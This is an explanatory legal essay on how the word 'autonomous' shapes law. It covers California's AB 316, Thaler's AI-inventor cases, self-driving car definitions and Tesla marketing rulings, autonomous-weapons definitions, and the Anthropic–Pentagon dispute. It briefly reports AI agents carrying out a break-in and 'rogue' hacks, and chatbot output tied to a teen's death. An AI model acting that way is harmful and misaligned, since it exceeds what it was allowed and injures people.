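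The amendment may also prevent juries from assigning fault to the software itself. It lets defendants point to the fault of another "person or entity", and software is presumably neither. If the pedestrian's losses came to a million dollars and the jurors thought the software was half to blame, they could not assign it half the fault and leave her 500,000 dollars short. A California jury probably couldn't have done this before 2026 either, so the benefit would be greater certainty.

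The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. But the Senate's appropriations staff expected that the bill might help plaintiffs win and encourage them to sue, and so cost the courts money. Their estimate makes sense only if the argument that the machine acted by itself had some chance of working, and nobody produced evidence that it had.

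### In the courts since January 2026

No court seems to have published a ruling that applies the new section as of early December 2026. The lawsuits over chatbots suggest this is because companies have been using other defenses, which AB 316 does not affect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, sued over the suicide of a 16-year-old, argued in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with invented characters, has claimed that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output. The National Law Review adds that companies may invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from claims over what other people post.

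The families who sue have no reason to say that the machine acted by itself either, because they want to prove that it was badly designed. The complaint in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) blames the company's "deliberate design decisions" and alleges that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". The company also has reason to avoid the claim, since it would have to tell a jury, and its customers, that it does not control what it sells. A company would be more tempted to make the claim if its AI agent had done something it plainly never wanted. But California's suit against OpenAI over the break-in by its AI agents in July 2026 alleges that the incident was foreseeable, which OpenAI could still contest under AB 316.

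Ohio's House Bill 469 includes a rule similar to California's AB 316 in its ban on AI personhood. A Texas AI law that took effect on the same day as AB 316 concentrates on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators, citing attacks by rogue agents, wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. The closest match to California's rule is Article 10 of UNCITRAL's model law. It does not use the word "autonomously", but under it, using an automated system is not by itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule.

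### Stephen Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has insisted for years that his machines act by themselves, a claim that companies avoid making about theirs. In 2018 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and described the work as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". He claimed the copyright for himself as the machine's owner. He also filed patent applications in several countries for a food container and an emergency light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the sole inventor.

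The American courts ruled against Thaler based on the wording of the statutes. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act defines the inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Among other things, the act measures the length of a copyright by the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, and neither rule makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, turning down the second in March 2026.

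Thaler said the machine had worked alone and the government did not contest it, so neither court had to find out whether this was true. As an alternative, he argued in the copyright case that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The judges refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office something else.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), under a statute that also requires the inventor to be a person. Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions as a farmer owns his cow's calf. Lord Kitchin answered that the rule about calves concerns physical things and doesn't extend to ideas. He added that the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

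A June 2024 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which involved the same machine and invention as the other cases, came close to testing that remark. The court agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but it accepted a version of Thaler's application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

Applicants who call AI a tool have had mixed results, and they have done better in patents than in copyright:

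| Applicant | Account of who made the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler, US copyright | The machine alone | Refusal, which the courts upheld |
| Thaler, US and UK patents | DABUS alone | Failure in both countries' courts |
| Thaler, German patent | Thaler, who caused DABUS to generate the invention | The court accepted him as inventor |
| Jason Allen, US copyright | Allen, with an image generator as his tool | Refusal |
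| Invoke, US copyright | A person who chose and arranged generated pieces | Registration in January 2025 |

Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he had made using Midjourney, an image generator, and said he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own contributions if he excluded the generated parts from his claim. He declined, and sued in 2024. The office holds that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the picture to count as its author. The company Invoke succeeded with a narrower claim, for the way a person had selected, coordinated and arranged the generated pieces. So calling the generator a "tool" is not enough to secure copyright, because officials also ask what the human contributed.

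The US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems, including generative ones, as instruments comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Its current guidance on AI-assisted inventions, issued in November 2025, replaced guidance from February 2024 that had borrowed a test from cases about joint inventors and asked whether each human made a significant contribution. The office now reasons that this test is for sharing credit between people, and that a lone inventor who uses AI needs no special rule. The inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

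That test is demanding if taken seriously. A chemist who asks an AI system for a new adhesive and copies down the formula it produces may not have conceived anything. But examiners presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors and seldom have reason to look further. If the chemist names herself as the inventor, she will probably get her patent, and whether she conceived the adhesive will come up only if a competitor later challenges the patent in court. Thaler lost because he named the machine as the inventor. The present rule therefore gives every later applicant a good reason to describe the machine's part as modestly as possible.

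## How did the word "autonomous" affect the law of cars?

Patent applicants benefit from playing down what a machine contributed, but carmakers have an incentive to emphasize it, because people will pay more for a car that seems to drive itself. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide which cars count as autonomous and who may advertise them that way.

### Nevada's changing definition

In 2011 Nevada became the first American state to legalize autonomous cars. Assembly Bill 511, reproduced in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without active intervention from a human operator. *NRS 482A.020* (2011), in the Nevada Revised Statutes, defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to "enable a machine to duplicate or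 mimic the behavior of human beings". This is one of the definitions of artificial intelligence that compare machines with people.

While the bill was still in committee, the legal scholar Ryan Calo had called its definition "unclear, even circular" in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011). The charge of circularity seems fair, since "drives itself" is just "autonomous" in plainer English. Calo also pointed out that many cars already had some autonomous features, and he doubted that legislators wanted the state to test and certify the Lexus LS 460L, which could park itself. The reference to AI did not exclude the Lexus, because a car that parks itself mimics a human parking, and even cruise control mimics a driver keeping a steady speed.

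Carmakers raised the same problem when the state's motor vehicle department wrote the detailed rules. The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) excluded cars with parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids, unless they could also do all the mechanical work of driving "without the active control or continuous monitoring of a natural person". The department refused to extend the exemption to every car that met federal safety standards, because no federal standards for autonomous vehicles existed. AI kept a small role, since companies had to demonstrate their car's "artificial intelligence and technology" to the department to get a testing license.

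In 2013 legislators moved the exclusion into the statute and dropped AI from the definition. The new term was "autonomous technology", which in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.025* (2015) meant technology that can drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers presented the bill. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013), the Alliance's Curt Augustine told Senator Joseph Hardy that the autonomous vehicle law changed none of Nevada's insurance rules. Hardy then remarked that "there is no driver, so no insurance is needed". Augustine replied that driverless cars were for the future and that for now somebody would still be at the wheel. Hardy may have been joking, but critics of the word "autonomous" fear that people will draw legal conclusions from it in this way.

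The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) replaced this definition too. The law now defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose automated driving system works at level 3, 4 or 5 of SAE International's taxonomy. Nevada kept "autonomous vehicle" as its legal term even though SAE considers "autonomous" a misnomer.

The 2017 act also settled who the "driver" is. Someone who switches on the system in a level 3 car is its driver under the traffic laws. So is the owner of a level 4 or 5 car who starts it, but a passenger who starts a robotaxi is not. The act treats the system as performing the physical acts that the law would otherwise require of a human driver, but does not make the system a driver. The current text, in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 482A* (2026), is the same on these points and does not define AI.

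The same cars would qualify if "automated" replaced "autonomous" in any of these versions. Adding "monitoring" did change the law's coverage, because someone must still watch the road in a Lexus that parks itself but not in a driverless car.

### Who has to watch the road?

The levels describe how driving is divided between a feature and the person in the driver's seat. The table follows the one-page chart that SAE International (2021) published with its standard.

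| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls the speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Need not watch, but must drive when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Does not have to take over while those conditions last |
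| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Never has to take over |

A level 2 car can hold its lane, keep its distance and brake in traffic, so from the passenger seat it may look like a level 3 car. They differ in what the person behind the wheel may do meanwhile. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

Suppose a woman reads a message on the highway while her car steers, and the car hits a truck that has stopped ahead. At level 2 she was driving carelessly, but at level 3, if the system never asked her to take over, she was doing what it allows, and her lawyer will blame the manufacturer. Nevada's act reflects this difference. In 2017 legislators removed the duty of the person behind the wheel to monitor the car's operation and kept only the duty to be able to take over.

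The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, including what it expects of the driver. A system that handles 99 trips out of 100 without help is still at level 2 if its maker requires constant supervision. This benefits the maker, because its car stays outside the rules for autonomous vehicles and the customer counts as the driver when something goes wrong. The taxonomy does not stop the maker from giving a level 2 system a name that suggests level 4.

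### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested how much such names matter. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. The survey covered five level 2 systems then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. Interviewers asked each driver about two of them, chosen at random, giving the system's name but not the car's brand or any description.

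According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The share was no higher than 33 percent for any other name. InsideEVs' *IIHS* gives 33 percent for ProPilot Assist and 27 percent for Super Cruise. Autopilot also had the highest share of people who thought it would be safe to read a book, text or look at the scenery, and 6 percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

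Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it monitored their gaze with a camera instead. The respondents were plainly not judging the technology, since they were most relaxed about hands-free driving under the name of a system whose owner's manual forbade it, and less relaxed about it under the name Super Cruise, which was built for it.

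It is less clear whether they were judging the word. Autopilot was already famous in 2018, so many respondents must have known that it belonged to Tesla, and some of the 15-point gap between it and ProPilot Assist may reflect the company's reputation. Respondents were also answering questions by phone about systems that few of them had used, and their answers may not match what they would do at highway speed. The survey supports Teoh's modest conclusion that a name cannot by itself teach people how to use a system but still influences what they think is safe. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* later found, in an experiment with 90 drivers, that much of what people believe from an introduction to such a system persists after they have driven with it.

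### California against "Autopilot"

Since 2023 California has barred carmakers and dealers from giving a driver-assistance feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. The law doesn't list forbidden names, so somebody has to show that a particular name breaks this standard. Bishop (2022) was therefore wrong to conclude, in *Tesla can no longer use the term “FSD” (Full Self-Driving) in California*, that the law had put an end to that name.

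The main case came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses manufacturers and dealers. In accusations dated November 2023, it alleged that Tesla had advertised its cars as if they were, or could become, autonomous. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports the department's position that the cars could not drive autonomously when the advertisements ran and still cannot. Tesla then dropped the phrase "Full Self-Driving Capability" and made clear that a driver must supervise the system, but it kept "Autopilot".

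An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and ruled against Tesla. The judge found that the company's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). The proposed penalty was a 30-day suspension of both of Tesla's licenses.

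On December 16, 2025, the California DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* explains that the department permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for a month. Tesla complied. The Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the department announced in February that it would not suspend sales.

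After more than two years of proceedings, the company had to give up one word and received no other penalty. The threat was still serious, because a month without sales in California would have cost far more than a new name. European regulators got a similar result before the product was widely on sale. In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany had called the name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval there. In the United States, the system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", even though "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving".

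Buyers who say the marketing cost them money have had a harder time. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that in October 2026 they were asking the full federal appeals court for the western states to let them sue as a group.

### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

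In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mainly responsible and Tesla partly responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that defends such cases, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

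In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jurors that the decision to call the system Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator overrode the car's cruise control.

A jury's verdict doesn't show how much one word mattered. The name probably mattered most to the punitive damages, because those depend on the company's attitude, and a misleading name is evidence of that. The claim for compensation had more to do with how the system worked. Tesla's allies also read the case this way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarizes a brief which argues that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard features, an engineering objection that would apply whatever the system was called.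 The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the punitive award on the grounds that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending.

### Britain's restricted words

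The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "automated" in its title and "autonomously" in its central test. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. Control and monitoring were also Nevada's criteria in 2013, and neither depends on AI.

A car on Autopilot whose driver has fallen asleep meets the definition of traveling autonomously, but meeting the definition doesn't mean the car is approved. Before authorizing a car as self-driving, the government must also be satisfied that it can travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. Authorization changes people's legal position, because the person in charge of an authorized car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself.

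Drivers of other cars have no such immunity, so a driver who wrongly believes that a car is self-driving risks prosecution as well as a crash. Parliament therefore made some marketing a crime. Section 78 reserves certain terms for authorized vehicles, and the government chose the terms in regulations that it published on July 7, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists all eight: "driverless", "self-driving", "drive itself", "drive autonomously", "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous" and "autonomous driving". The rules take effect on January 7, 2027. The restriction on "automated" and "autonomous" is narrower. It applies to descriptions of a vehicle as a whole and should still allow a phrase like "automated emergency braking".

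"Automated" is on the list, though engineers recommend it as the cautious alternative to "autonomous". Drivers take both words to mean that the car will do the driving, and the danger comes from that message, even if a philosopher may care whether the car governs itself.

"Autopilot" is missing from the list, although it did worst in Teoh's survey and lost in California. The British rules would cover "Full Self-Driving", which California has left alone. Terms not on the list can still break the law under section 79, which forbids marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government is leaving "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to that offense, and "Autopilot" would presumably fall under it too. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) adds that ordinary consumer law on misleading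 advertising still applies.

A list of restricted terms is easy to obey but also easy to evade, while a general ban on confusing wording is harder to obey and harder to evade. Having both seems sensible. California had only a general standard, so it needed a hearing before a judge to remove a single word.

### Was it the name or the design?

The best evidence for blaming the design comes from a survey of owners of three systems, reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Owners of Super Cruise or Autopilot were more likely than owners of ProPilot Assist to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. If names determined behavior, Super Cruise owners should have resembled ProPilot Assist owners, since Teoh's respondents had been slightly more cautious about Super Cruise.

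Super Cruise and Autopilot both stop centering the car in its lane when the driver turns the wheel, while ProPilot Assist keeps working and lets the driver make adjustments. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* links this kind of shared steering to greater attention. The comparison is imperfect because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, so its owners were partly using it as intended, and because people who like to look away from the road may choose different cars in the first place.

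The Key Largo crash supports the same conclusion. A camera that tracked McGee's gaze, like the one in Super Cruise, might have warned him while he was bent over. The warning might also have come too late, or made no difference because his foot was on the accelerator. But the camera would have been more likely to help than a more modest name for the system, since people also reached for dropped phones in cars with no automation.

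The name was still a cause, though a smaller one. It gave drivers a wrong idea of what they could safely do, and the design did not correct them when they acted on it. Either fault alone would have done less harm. Changing a name costs very little, so regulators can justify forbidding a misleading one without showing that it caused most of the harm.

State agencies may have another reason to focus on names. Design standards for cars are mostly a federal matter in the United States, and in 2012 the Nevada DMV admitted that it lacked the expertise to write technical safety tests. An agency doesn't need engineers to judge that the name "Autopilot" promises too much. Meanwhile, the federal regulator has been investigating how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility, in a probe covering 3.2 million vehicles, Electrek reports.

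Better evidence of the name's effect may come from Tesla. If European regulators approve Tesla Assisted Driving widely, much the same system will be on the road under a cautious name in Europe and a boastful one in America. Differences in roads, rules and software settings will blur the comparison, but it would draw on actual driving, which Teoh's telephone survey could not.

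## How did the word "autonomous" affect rules on weapons?

Carmakers like customers to think of their cars as autonomous. Governments with advanced weapons have a reason to avoid the word, because campaigners and many other governments want to ban or restrict whatever counts as an autonomous weapon. For years each government could choose its own definition, and some chose definitions that no existing weapon meets.

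The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a useful weapon for comparing the definitions. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew launch it into an area without needing to know where any particular radar is. It listens for radar signals, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defense systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. People decided that hostile radars were lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody picked the particular radar that the Harpy destroys.

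### The definitions

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. As quoted in Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, it covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

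The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any weapons. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but "semi-autonomous" weapons are exempt. According to European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), a weapon can do much of the work itself and still be semi-autonomous if an operator controls the selection of "individual targets and specific target groups". A crew that had located a missile battery and launched a Harpy at its radars could perhaps claim this exception, but a crew that launched one to search for any radars in the area could not.

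The United Kingdom used a much stricter definition. From 2011 its military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which could then choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed preset rules was "automated". The Harpy cannot understand intent, so it counted as automated, and the government's assurance that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons did not rule out buying something similar. The British definition kept some of the word's legal and moral sense, since it implied a mind that understands what its commander wants.

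China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a working paper of April 2018. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control for the whole task, be impossible to terminate once started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. It must also learn from its environment and expand its abilities beyond human expectations, an extreme form of continued learning. The Harpy does not meet this definition, because it attacks only the radars in its library and does not learn. Few generals would be likely to want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to weapons that meet this definition would add very little.

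The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a definition close to the American one. The ICRC's web page *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A longer version, quoted in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, adds that a person activates the weapon and information from its surroundings then triggers the strike. Even a landmine arguably fits this definition, since a footstep sets it off.

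Governments have negotiated their own text in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's working text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted the final version on September 4, 2026. That version, which appears in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it.

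The Harpy's makers built it to destroy equipment, but it can also kill, because radars often have crews. The reference to loss of life therefore does not seem to exclude it. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that a system's capability matters, rather than its purpose. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

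The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which means a group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category, such as "hostile radars in this area", and the weapon finds its own targets within it, the definition still applies.

| Definition | Does it cover a Harpy? | What follows for a Harpy |
|---|---|---|
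| US directive | Yes, unless the crew chose the particular radars | The human-judgment requirement and usually senior approval, if American forces developed it |
| Former UK doctrine | No. It understands no intent. | Nothing extra |
| China, 2018 | No. It attacks only listed radars and does not learn. | Nothing extra |
| ICRC | Yes | Proposed limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use, but no ban if its effects are predictable |
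| UN expert group, 2026 | Yes, on the chair's reading | Agreed elements on human control and judgment, with no binding force |

The laws of war apply to a Harpy under every definition, so its users may never aim it at civilians. The definitions determine only whether additional rules would apply.

### Did governments set the bar high on purpose?

Critics argue that a government that defines autonomous weapons as something nobody can build can promise never to build them, or even support a ban, without giving anything up. The best example is China, which bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s. In April 2018 it supported a ban on the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition excluded the Harpies. The same month, a House of Lords committee found that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments and urged a change, which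 the government declined to make.

There is weaker evidence about why states chose their definitions than about the effects of those definitions. Britain's dates from 2011, before the campaign against "killer robots" began, so it cannot have been written to evade that campaign. Britain's decision to keep it afterwards is harder to excuse. European Security & Defence reports that by 2023 Britain had joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in a definition close to the American one. China published its list after four years of talks, when its diplomats knew what others wanted to restrict.

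Defenders of a narrow definition reply that it makes agreement possible. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new rule, and governments will not give up weapons they already rely on. A ban on the worst cases would be a start. The parties did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them. But blinding lasers were real products that some armies might have bought, whereas hardly anybody wanted the weapon in China's paper.

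The group's 2026 consensus on a definition that covers the Harpy also counts against this reply. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu had named the definition as one of the main disagreements and doubted that the group would settle them. The group compromised on the duties instead. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to weapons' design and development and to ethical considerations. The final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

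Governments probably accepted a broad definition because it had so few legal consequences. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25, which contains the definition, was only descriptive and that the elements created no new legal obligations. Governments seem to find it easier to agree on a broad definition with weak duties, or on a strong ban with a definition that covers no weapons, than on a broad definition with strong duties.

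During the negotiations, the group dropped the verb "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to count as autonomous, a government could argue that its weapon is exempt because a person did part of the identifying. Sari mentions this concern and recommends dropping the verb. People always do some of the identifying, because someone has to write the target library.

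He also warns that the final text may cover too much. The draft's phrase "functionally integrated" excluded equipment that a weapon can do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text's "operating together" is looser, so a sensor that might one day send data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of it and need a legal review.

The definition also leaves out AI systems that only advise on targets. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the debate has concentrated on weapons that select and engage targets themselves, although some argue that advisory systems raise similar concerns. If an officer approves a hundred suggested targets in an hour, each gets an average of 36 seconds, but the weapons that carry out the strikes are not autonomous under the definition because a human has intervened every time.

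### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It shifts attention from the machine to the people using it. Diplomats who cannot agree how independent a weapon must be to count as autonomous may still agree on what a person must know and do before it fires. The idea would also apply to the officer with 36 seconds per target, who falls outside the definitions of autonomous weapons.

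But "meaningful" sets no threshold for human control. Suppose one crew launches a Harpy for half an hour over an empty desert where only the enemy has radars, and another launches one for several hours along a busy coast. In both cases, a person chose the area and approved the target library. The first crew seems to be in control, but people will disagree about the second.

The ICRC tries to make the requirement exact by saying that humans must make the legal judgments before they activate a weapon, and must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. Sari replies that the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they attack, and at launch nobody knows which object that will be. People can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the vehicle a sensor later finds is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. So the machine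 has to do some of the verifying, and he thinks phrases like "meaningful human control" give little guidance on what compliance requires.

He is right that the weapon does some of the checking, but the ICRC's approach works better for some weapons than for others. Few civilian objects transmit like a missile-guidance radar, so a careful crew can limit a Harpy to places where anything that matches is almost certainly a lawful target. That is harder with a bomb that recognizes vehicles by their appearance. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) later made a more concrete proposal, to regulate target profiles, the sets of conditions under which a weapon applies force. A treaty could, for instance, allow profiles of radars and forbid profiles of people.

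Governments have preferred their own phrases. The American directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the UN draft of December 2025 uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither is more exact than the original phrase. Governments were cautious partly for legal reasons, since a new term can alter existing obligations. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) discusses this risk.

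The final text requires human control and judgment, but governments interpret this requirement differently. Turkey's delegate said it does not mean constant direct control. According to the UN's transcript, Russia's delegate told a later meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

The draft's list of measures was more useful than any of these phrases. It called for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also said states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A Harpy would already comply with this clause. The clause is the closest the text comes to addressing alignment-relevant risk, because it concerns a weapon that departs from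 the task its users set. Some version of it seems to have survived, since Turkey's delegate commented on a paragraph about mission parameters just before the report was finished.

### The November 2026 conference

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026. Supporters of a binding treaty wanted the conference to authorize negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent a treaty mandate.

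The delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador, who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules. Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. The new mandate is a little better than that, because the group must now draft an instrument, not just the elements of one.

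The definition is largely agreed, so the remaining dispute is about whether the rules attached to it should be legally binding. The definition could be disputed again if a treaty used it to determine which weapons are restricted. A government that owns Harpies would then have reason to object to wording that was harmless in a document without legal force.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

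A contract dispute in the United States raised a similar question. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the Department of Defense's use of its AI model, Claude. The limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on February 26. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run them, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement but had to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The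 department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March.

The supplier and the department said much the same about the weapons themselves, but they disagreed over whether the contract should set the limit, or the law and the department's own policy. This matters because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the department can rewrite the directive. Replacing "autonomous" with "automated" in the contract would not have narrowed the disagreement.

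The word "fully" could have caused trouble later, because Anthropic's limit might not have covered a weapon that a supervisor can override. The directive treats such a weapon as autonomous, but the weapon does not take humans out of the loop entirely. A Harpy that nobody supervises after launch is fully autonomous in Amodei's sense, although it needs no model like Claude. Its makers can test its radar library against known signals before launch, whereas Amodei's objection about reliability applies to general-purpose models, which nobody can test against everything they might meet on a battlefield.

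## What follows in law when a machine is said to learn?

Diplomats drafting the UN text on autonomous weapons wanted to stop a weapon from changing its own mission through real-time machine learning. Medical regulators had already faced a milder version of that problem, because a program that reads scans can keep changing after a hospital buys it. The word "learning" also matters in copyright law, where AI companies compare training a model on books to a person reading them.

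### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many medical devices before anyone may sell them. The authorization covers a particular design, so a maker that later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety has to apply again. This works well enough for a hip implant, but the maker of a program that frequently changes itself might have to apply again each time.

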